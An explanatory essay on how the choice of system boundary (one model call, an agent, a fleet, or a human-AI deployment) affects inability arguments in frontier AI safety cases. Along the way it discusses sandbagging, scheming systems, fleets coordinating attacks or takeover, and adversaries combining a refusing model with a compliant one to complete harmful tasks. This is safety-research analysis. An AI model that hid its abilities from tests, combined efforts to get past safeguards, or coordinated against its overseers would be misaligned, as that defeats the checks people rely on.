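# Choosing the system boundary for inability arguments in AI safety cases

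## What does an inability argument claim, and about which system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have long written safety cases, and researchers, governments and AI companies have begun adapting them to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The simplest safety case for an AI system rests on an inability argument, which is an argument that the system could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried.

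An inability argument needs to specify which system it is about. "The system" may mean a trained model answering one question, the same model working for days with tools, thousands of copies running at once, or all those copies together with the people who use them. The system boundary separates the system that a capability claim is about from its surroundings. Widening that boundary can make a true claim of inability false.

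### Safety cases and the place of inability

Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown safety by following fixed design rules, and critics objected that this did not push them to examine their own systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and divides a safety case into four components: objectives that define what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that lists the conditions under which all of this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator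 then decides whether the system may go ahead. Critics say that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and review that the exercise can produce false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets the inability argument beside two others a developer can make. In a control argument, the developer claims that existing safeguards stop the system from doing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could do harm but claims that it reliably will not. An inability argument is the easiest to make for a weak system because it needs neither working safeguards nor any knowledge of how the model is inclined to behave. It is also very common. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template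 for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that anyone who uses a capability test to show that a model is safe is already making one, whether or not they write it down.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary system, a network of one trillion parameters open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system crosses none of a list of capability "red lines", and the evidence includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers. As a buffer, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software, and for a set amount of further training. The developer must write a new safety case once the system exceeds this allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as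 an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

Even so, the sketch contains two systems. The objective concerns the whole deployment, since a disaster that starts in any conversation counts against it. The system description concerns one network, and gives its size, training and access rules but not how many copies will run. Suppose the deployment handles a billion conversations a year, and each has the same independent chance of starting such a disaster. To meet the objective, that chance would have to stay below one in 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far too small for any test to measure. An inability argument can avoid this problem only if the harm has to happen inside a single conversation. In that case, if no conversation can cause the disaster, the number of conversations does not matter.

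### Capability thresholds and elicitation

The red lines in the sketch closely resemble capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that a developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument. Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, whose wording differs a good deal between companies. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, but a safety case covers one system. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must do more than show that a model falls below the company's thresholds, because the developer must also explain why a system below them is safe.

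The AI Security Institute holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or in the placement of the threshold can then change the conclusion.

The main source of such errors is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser, extra training on similar tasks or a larger budget. Under-elicitation means getting a result below what the system could achieve with such help. Inability arguments are unusually vulnerable to it because their evidence consists of failures, which can come from a careless test as easily as from a weak model.

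### The cyber template, step by step

The most detailed public model of an inability argument is the template by Goemans and colleagues, which covers cyberattacks. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The template starts from the broad claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it down into narrower claims until each is specific enough to settle with evidence.

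Goemans and colleagues first divide total cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen so far. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks they rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. Only the claim about conventional attacks is an inability argument, because only that claim rests on what the system cannot do.

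Conventional attacks then divide into risk models. A risk model consists of a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with no security training, uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The template ranks threat actors in seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced state. The harm to rule out is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Here uplift counts only if the system raises the data analyst to a higher tier, such as that of a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of experience. Developers need to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those requiring the least sophisticated capabilities, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder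 ones.

A developer cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the next step replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises on which performance should track performance in the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, so that a computer can grade the result immediately. To interpret a score, the developer also needs to know how a real non-expert and a real apprentice would score with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues list ways this step can fail, which they call defeaters. For instance, commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick tasks that the system does badly on, and separate scores may not reflect what several skills achieve in combination.

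In the last step, the developer turns proxy tasks into evaluations. The developer can give the system to human volunteers and measure their uplift, run the system on the tasks alone, or run it with a person who offers hints and repairs. The developer must then justify why the chosen evaluation is sufficient, which mostly means ruling out under-elicitation. Modest prompting may be enough if the threat actor is a novice, but for an expert attacker the developer needs to use the best known tools, software and extra training, and keep going until further work brings little gain. The model may also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Extra training on worked solutions gives some protection against this, though Goemans and colleagues note that it can fail, for example when the solutions are poorly suited to the model.

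### Where the template leaves "the system" open

The template's long table of definitions gives exact dollar amounts for several terms, but it defines "AI System" only as "The hypothetical AI system that is being assessed in this safety case template." That is a reasonable placeholder for a general template, but what is being assessed changes from step to step. The top claim concerns a deployed system, the risk model concerns a person equipped with that system, and the automated evaluation may concern a program built around it. Goemans and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could build such a program and get more out of it than by using the system directly. They ask for a separate evaluation of that scenario, so a developer who follows the template closely will test at least two different things under the name "AI System."

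The definitions of the threat actors partly determine the system boundary. The data analyst has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while the well-resourced state has between $10 million and $1 billion, and years. These budgets limit how much computing the attacker can buy, and so how many copies of the model can run. This works tolerably well for misuse by outsiders. It doesn't help when the danger lies in what AI systems do inside the company that built them, because the developer supplies the hardware and no outside budget sets the limit.

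Goemans and colleagues count more skilled attacks as uplift, but not larger or more frequent ones. They also consider only AI that helps people, not AI that acts on its own. They leave the excluded cases to later work, although both exclusions directly affect the choice of system boundary. A system that let one data analyst run ten thousand ordinary attacks at once, without making anyone more skilled, could pass every test in their worked example.

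### Four boundaries

The narrowest candidate system is a single model call, meaning one input to a trained model and the output it returns. For example, someone pastes in a letter in Portuguese and gets back an English translation.

An agent is a model working on a task over many steps inside a scaffold, which is the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. For example, when a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the assistant opens files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

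A fleet is all the agent instances running in a deployment. For example, an airline's help desk may have three thousand copies of one agent rebooking passengers on the morning of a storm. These copies are a fleet even if none of them has information about the others.

A human-AI deployment consists of a fleet and the people who direct, check or use its work. In an accounting firm, for example, agents draft the tax returns, while the staff decide which clients come first, correct the drafts and sign the returns.

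The claim "this system cannot build a more capable successor" shows how much these boundaries differ. It matters because an AI system that could build one might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to check the results.

| Boundary | What the sentence then claims | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | No single output contains a design and code that, when run, yield a more capable model | One answer that a person could run unchanged to train a better model |
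| Agent | One agent, given tools, computing power and time, cannot do the research, write the code and complete the training | One agent finishing the whole project within its budget |
| Fleet | All the agents in the deployment cannot do it between them, whether or not they communicate | Many agents each finishing a part, and the parts adding up to a successor |
| Human-AI deployment | The developer's staff and its agents together cannot do it | The company's next and better model |

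An inability claim about a single model call is the easiest to defend, because research on training methods depends on experiments, and a single output ends before anyone has run one. It is also the least reassuring claim, since one output might still contain the idea that a team of engineers had been missing.

What an agent can do depends heavily on its hardware. No agent, however capable, can train a frontier model without access to a large computing cluster, and neither could the best human researcher. A developer who reports that failure as inability is describing the agent's surroundings rather than the model. If the developer later grants access, the claim is no longer true, even though the model has not changed.

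At the widest boundary, which includes the developer's staff as well as its AI agents, the claim that the system cannot build more capable successors is false for any company still improving its models. To make a true claim about this human-AI deployment, the developer has to change the claim's form, for instance to "our staff with these agents do not make progress much faster than they would without them". This claim compares speeds, so a pass or fail on a set of test tasks does not establish it.

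The four claims also differ in logical strength. A fleet contains its agents, so if the whole fleet cannot build a successor, no single agent in it can. Inferring the fleet's inability from one agent's inability requires further premises about how the agents' work combines.

### Inability arguments in 2026

Goemans and colleagues wrote about the models of 2024. Models have since become much more capable, but published risk assessments still rely heavily on inability arguments. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. The first is an inability claim: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

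In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training, which tries to give a model the aims its developer intends. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance from limited capabilities weakens as capabilities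 grow, unless evidence about alignment or safeguards improves quickly enough to replace it.

It also matters whose capabilities the argument refers to. Anthropic attributes covert capabilities to "models", while several later claims in the same argument concern harm from "internal usage" and "external usage", which include both the agents doing the work and the people working with them.

The same question arises in assessments of automated research, the area closest to the successor example. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. By November, with much fuller access to Anthropic's data, METR accepted that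 the July models posed a low catastrophic risk of this kind, but noted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both assessments attribute the risk to models, although automating a research department would take many agents and the company's own computing clusters.

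## When does inability of a part show inability of the whole?

A developer who draws a conclusion about many agents from a finding about one model extends a claim across a system boundary. Whether such an inference is sound depends on its direction, from part to whole or from whole to part.

### From the whole to the part

A larger system can do anything that a smaller system inside it can do, because it can always run the smaller one and leave the rest idle. So if the larger system cannot do a task, the smaller one cannot either. The reverse does not hold, since four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone.

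The larger system must have all the smaller one's options, though. Suppose a lone agent can use an entire computing cluster for a week, while each agent in a fleet of a hundred gets a hundredth of it and nobody can reassign the shares. The fleet has more agents and the same hardware, but it may fail at something the lone agent can do.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves both halves of this in a simple model. A system starts with a set of capabilities, and rules state which capabilities together produce a new one. The rules are applied until nothing new appears, and the system is safe if it never reaches a forbidden capability. Adding a capability never takes another away, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. However, two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. The proof uses two capabilities, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, that together produce a forbidden capability,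 f. An agent with only u<sub>1</sub> or only u<sub>2</sub> can't reach f, but the two agents together can. In the successor example, u<sub>1</sub> might be the ability to devise a better training method and u<sub>2</sub> the ability to run training across thousands of chips.

Spera does not present the mathematics as new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves the same one-way implication for the "skills" that developers add to agents. If two skills are safe together, each is safe alone, but two skills that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

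Spera's model also shows when inability of the parts implies inability of the whole. If every rule has a single precondition, anything two agents can reach together could be reached by one of them alone. The inference from parts to whole fails only when a task needs two things at once. Spera found such joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. These were everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often dangerous tasks have the same structure.

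The model leaves out quantity. It represents an agent as a set of capabilities, and adding the same members to a set again does not change it, so a thousand copies of one agent count as no more capable than one. The piano movers all have the same ability, and they succeed because their strength adds up. A developer who infers a fleet's inability from one agent's has to rule out gains from both complementary skills and numbers.

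### Achievable and observed performance

A group's achievable performance is always at least as good as its best member's. Achievable performance is the best result a system could get if it, or whoever runs it, used its options as well as possible. Observed performance is the result the system gets when people run it in a particular way, so a committee may still do worse in practice than its best member would alone.

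Let S be the set of methods a system could use on a task, and let p(s) be its chance of success with method s. Achievable performance is the highest value of p(s) over all s in S. Adding methods to S cannot lower that maximum, because the old methods remain available. Observed performance is p(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the method people used, which may be a poor choice.

Observed performance can fall sharply when agents work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, giving each the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, agents working independently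 did 70% worse than a single agent. Splitting a fixed budget left each team member with less room to reason, and agents lost information when they compressed what they knew into messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gains from adding agents level off or reverse.

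This does not contradict the rule about maxima, because a team could match the lone agent by giving one member the whole budget and leaving the others idle. The teams in the experiment were not designed to work that way.

A required human check can make a whole system slower than the agent within it. If an engineer must approve every change an agent makes to a training run, the two together may take months over work that the agent alone would finish in a week. Their slow progress does not show that the agent is unable to work faster, since someone could remove the approval step.

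An inability claim must be based on the best performance a system can achieve, because people trying to cause harm will not stick with a badly organised team. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) make this an explicit assumption in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which sketches safety cases for AI systems that might covertly pursue aims of their own. They require either that tests bring out performance close to the "ceiling" of the system's capabilities or that the developer know how to extrapolate from the test result to that ceiling. So a fleet's failure in a trial is good evidence of inability, whether of the fleet or of any agent in it, only if the testers organised the fleet about as well as anyone could.

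Even a deliberate search for a model's maximum capability may underestimate it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to find the most dangerous performance of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It lists small and narrow training sets among its limitations, and these may have kept the result below the maximum.

Some guidance calls for assessing a model's capability ceiling only when outsiders can modify the model. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the assessor of a downloadable model considers what a well-resourced actor could get it to do with further training. The assessor of a proprietary model may instead consider the deployed product, with its refusals and monitoring switched on. This is a reasonable way to estimate the product's risk, but a low score is not evidence of inability, because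 the model may refuse tasks it can do. The safety case for such a product rests on a control or trustworthiness argument.

### The usual argument, premise by premise

When a developer cites a failed test to show that a deployment is safe, the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The model failed the test.
2. The test drew out the model's best performance.
3. The deployed system adds nothing that matters for the task.
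4. So the deployed system cannot do the task.

The argument from a failed test to inability in deployment has three premises: the model failed the test, the test drew out the model's best performance, and deployment adds nothing that matters. The test record establishes the first, and testers can at least reduce doubt about the second by trying harder to elicit the capability. The choice of system boundary matters for the third, which depends on how many agents will run, what tools they will have and who will work with them.

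Suppose one agent gets a day and eight chips to improve the training method of a small model, and fails. If the developer then deploys one agent with a day and eight chips, deployment adds almost nothing to what was tested, so the conclusion follows easily. If the developer deploys ten thousand agents with access to the company's cluster, the third premise becomes a large claim about research, that no way of dividing the work and no bigger experiment would let them succeed. For a human-AI deployment, the premise is that the staff add nothing that matters, even though they built all the company's earlier models. The test result and the quality of the elicitation are the same in all three cases.

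A developer can meet some of this burden by including more of the deployment in the test. The model's "best" might mean its best with a plain prompt, or its best with a good scaffold, a team of copies and an expert to help. A broader test leaves less for the deployment to add, but each addition to the test multiplies the arrangements that testers must try before they can say they have found the best one.

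Testers may not know everything that deployment will add. Balesni and colleagues suggest that some capabilities might become apparent only in wide deployment, when a system interacts with millions of people and with other AI systems. They also consider arguments that rest on what a system has not been given, such as internet access. These arguments weaken as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system might obtain such things without anyone intending it to.

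Taken literally, the third premise is almost always false, because deployment always adds something. The argument requires only that deployment add less than the distance between the test result and the dangerous capability level. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this distance a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model fails even the easier versions, the margin is wide. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case is one such margin.

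### Safe models in combination

The third premise can fail because of a model that the developer never tested. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested pairs of models on harmful tasks, typically combining a highly capable model that refused harmful requests with a less capable one that complied. The pairs generally succeeded more often than either model alone, sometimes far more often. In the most striking case, neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

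The weaker models in this result were "safe" mostly because they lacked skill, and the stronger ones mostly because they refused, so the experiment does not show two incapable models becoming capable together. The weaker model matters more for inability arguments, because its user could do something that the model's own test results seemed to rule out, even though the model had not changed. The finding also undermines a trustworthiness argument for the stronger model, which can contribute to a harm without producing a harmful output.

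The evidence is limited because the tasks were synthetic and another AI model graded most of the results. On one set of tasks, some of the weaker models succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so combining models often raised a success rate without creating a new ability. In their formal description, Jones and colleagues treat several copies of one model as equivalent to the model itself, which leaves out gains from adding copies, as Spera's model also does. They do suggest that many copies could have effects that one copy lacks, but leave this to later work.

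Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) later extended this work in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They found that help from a safeguarded frontier model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between an openly available model and an unrestricted frontier model.

Another company's release can make a developer's safety case out of date. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new model creates new combinations. This requires more of developers than testing once before release, and they can only partly do it, because they cannot test combinations with models that do not exist yet.

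### Clymer and colleagues' macrosystem

A developer could avoid reasoning from parts to whole by analysing the whole deployment at once, but there is probably no general method for doing this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. If memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm does exist, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper adds that agents individually proven safe can still behave unsafely as a group. These results concern what agents will do, whereas an inability argument concerns what they could do. They also apply to methods that must work for every possible agent, and a developer needs to analyse only one deployment.

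Clymer and colleagues take a middle course by asking the developer to start from the whole, split it into manageable pieces, and then examine how the pieces interact. They call the whole an AI macrosystem, a collection of AI models, ordinary software and people. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The macrosystem is thus wider than a fleet, but it is narrower than a human-AI deployment because users are part of its surroundings.

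After describing the macrosystem, the developer lists the unacceptable outcomes and justifies any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders will not steal the models. The developer then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, each typically an agent plus a classifier that monitors its outputs, and argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome "unilaterally", meaning without meaningful help from other subsystems. Because a developer who catches one failed attempt can tighten controls before the next, Clymer and colleagues do not simply compound one subsystem's risk over all of them.

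Interactions come last. The developer looks for harmful strategies that are easier for a group than for one subsystem. Clymer and colleagues give three examples:

- many systems attack at the same moment, so that the developer has no time to respond;
- systems that help run hospitals or power grids threaten to stop;
- systems pool their knowledge on a project too hard for any one of them.

The developer then estimates whether the systems could carry out such a strategy together, and whether they would be inclined to. In the successor example, assessing single subsystems addresses the claim about one agent, and assessing interactions addresses the claim about the fleet.

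This framework requires the developer to defend the third premise openly, as a separate step, which is its great merit. Unfortunately, that step also has the weakest methods. Clymer and colleagues admit that extra training on worked solutions, the usual check for hidden ability in a single system, would be difficult for a large group, such as a thousand AI systems being trained to coordinate a takeover of a mock AI company. They propose instead to measure how the quality of the systems' research changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. That would be useful, but it would measure only observed performance. If a thousand agents did no better than ten, extra agents might be useless for the task, or the testers might have organised them badly. The results from Kim and colleagues make bad organisation a serious possibility.

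### Inability "in any realistic setting"

Clymer and colleagues require that, for an inability argument, the systems be incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". Those settings include unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, and a world in which the developer has released the systems openly and removed every restriction. In their example, a diamond needs no protection from a robber who is an infant and cannot walk. An adult robber in jail cannot steal it either, but only because of the jail, and an argument that depends on the jail is a control argument.

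Balesni and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a system is unable to do something if it would fail even without human attempts to prevent it. Read literally, this definition removes obstacles but does not add resources. An agent that cannot train a frontier model because it has no computing cluster would therefore count as unable. Under the stricter definition, it would count as unable only if it would also fail with a cluster, at least if getting access to one is realistic.

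The stricter definition does not fully settle the boundary, because someone still has to decide what a realistic setting contains. Inside an AI company, a research agent's realistic setting includes the cluster, thousands of other agents and the research staff. Assessing the agent "unilaterally" deliberately excludes the other agents, so it cannot establish inability in that setting without the assessment of interactions.

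Including everyone also raises the question of what it means for one agent to cause the outcome. Clymer and colleagues hold that a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems. Suppose a developer applied this test to the building of a successor model, one agent at a time. The developer would almost certainly finish the successor without any one agent, so no agent would count as a cause, even if the whole fleet had doubled the speed of the work. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the test to all the AI systems in the macrosystem together. To do the same for the successor, the developer would have to estimate what its staff could have built without any agents.

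## How much can a scaffolded agent do that a single model call cannot?

The smallest way to widen the system boundary is to go from one model call to one agent, which adds only ordinary software and more computation to the same trained model. Even so, a model that fails a task in one call often completes it inside a scaffold, so tests of single calls are weak evidence about what agents can do.

### One task as a call and as an agent

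Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, observe that a single model call is poorly suited to some tasks, such as those that involve trial and error or last long enough to require memory. A scaffold addresses this by passing the results of each call into the next. In ReAct, one of the simplest designs, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats.

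A small version of the successor example is the task of making a small language model's training script run faster without making the resulting model worse. In a single call, an engineer pastes in the script and the model returns a revised one. It might raise the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each training step, and rewrite a slow calculation. The model cannot run either version of the script. If the new learning rate makes training collapse, or one line has a typo, the answer is useless, and the engineer finds out only after the call has ended.

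Suppose the same model works inside a scaffold. It first runs the original script, which takes 40 minutes. It raises the learning rate and training collapses, so it tries a smaller increase and gets down to 34 minutes. A timing tool then shows that a third of the remaining time is spent loading data, which nobody could have known from reading the script. The agent rewrites that part and reaches 25 minutes, but a check shows that the new version skips some of the data, so it fixes the mistake. By now the log of its work is too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold has the model write a summary and continue from that. After several dozen experiments, the agent reruns its best version three times to check that the result was not luck, and submits it.

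The model was no better at any one step than it had been in the single call. Tools gave it facts about the machine that it could not have learned by reasoning alone, and the summary let it continue the task. Because it could check its work, mistakes that would have ruined a single answer only slowed it down.

### Compute-equivalent gains in 2023

Davidson and colleagues used a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain, to compare improvements made to a model after its main training. These included scaffolds, tools, better prompts, ways of choosing among several answers, and small amounts of further training. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the improvement. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test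 tasks) as much as training with five times the computation would have.

Davidson and colleagues' clearest example of a scaffold is LATS, which lets a model write code, test it and search among possible next steps. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 more than a tenfold increase in training computation would have. In exchange, LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Most of the improvements in their survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

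These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often calculate only a lower bound. They also caution that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. The measure also fails in the cases that matter most for inability arguments. For example, a model can carry out a chemical synthesis only if it is connected to laboratory equipment, however long it is trained, so no multiple can express what the equipment adds. A developer therefore can't work out what an agent can do by multiplying a single-call score by a typical scaffolding gain.

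### How success rises with the token budget

A long run consumes many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in a narrow cybersecurity suite only when the limit was raised to 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In The Last Ones, a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set the limit at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models could not complete the exercise.

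The institute also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these usually matter most to a safety case. The finding is based only on cybersecurity and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

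McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the fuller experiment. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with a simple ReAct-style scaffold, making five attempts at each task and allowing many submissions per attempt. For five of the benchmarks, they compared the usual budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
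|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. From a smaller starting budget of 1 million tokens, the institute reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises to 10 million. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger produced almost no gain. The institute suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. The FrontierMath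 result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models' success rate rose by 25.2 percentage points after the first submission when they were told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 points when they could resubmit without being told. In real use, an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, and an agent improving a training script can measure the speed of each version. An inability test that withholds such feedback may therefore underestimate what either can do.

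### Stating the budget in the claim

METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, treats an agent's score, s<sub>A</sub>(x), as a function of the resources it uses, x, which may be money, tokens or time. Most tests report the score at one fixed x. That is enough if the curve flattens early, but if it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound and there is no plateau to report instead.

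In these terms, an inability claim about an agent is the claim that s<sub>A</sub>(x) stays below some dangerous score for every x up to X, where X is the most anyone could spend in the setting the claim covers. A developer who reports a score at a fixed budget still has to show that the budget was close to X or that the curve had gone flat. For research tasks, x should also include the cost of experiments, because an agent with unlimited tokens but only one chip could test very few training methods.

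Cunningham also defines an expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. This suits the successor example because both people and agents can work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public version of the training-script task. METR's work on the expenditure horizon (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that beats people on a $100 budget but falls behind on a $10,000 budget would be a cheap assistant, not a substitute for a research team.

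In April, Cunningham (2026) argued in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, so extra spending soon hits "a wall". If so, a test with a moderately generous budget would find nearly everything an agent could do. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on the narrow cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The two findings may be compatible, because 50 million tokens can cost less than the expert time they replace. Even so, a developer cannot assume that an agent will stop improving within the usual test budget.

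### METR's time horizon

The best-known summary of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve of success against human time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

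p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Agents can also complete tasks longer than their horizon. With β equal to 1, an agent would complete a fifth of tasks four times as long. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer cannot show inability with a 50% horizon alone, because a system that succeeds at a dangerous task one time in ten is able to do it.

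Recent horizons are long and uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The main reason is that the test suite has too few long tasks. According to METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

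The choice of tasks and of curve adds further error. METR's study of its modelling assumptions (2026) found that the mix of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, equal multiples of human time are not equally difficult steps for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

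### When the tasks run out

Once an agent solves nearly every task in a suite, the suite contains almost none of the failures that an inability argument relies on, and any claim about harder tasks depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how sensitive such an estimate can be to assumptions. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without any written reasoning, a tighter restriction than an ordinary model call. The model had perfect scores on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and its estimated time horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, and assuming the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

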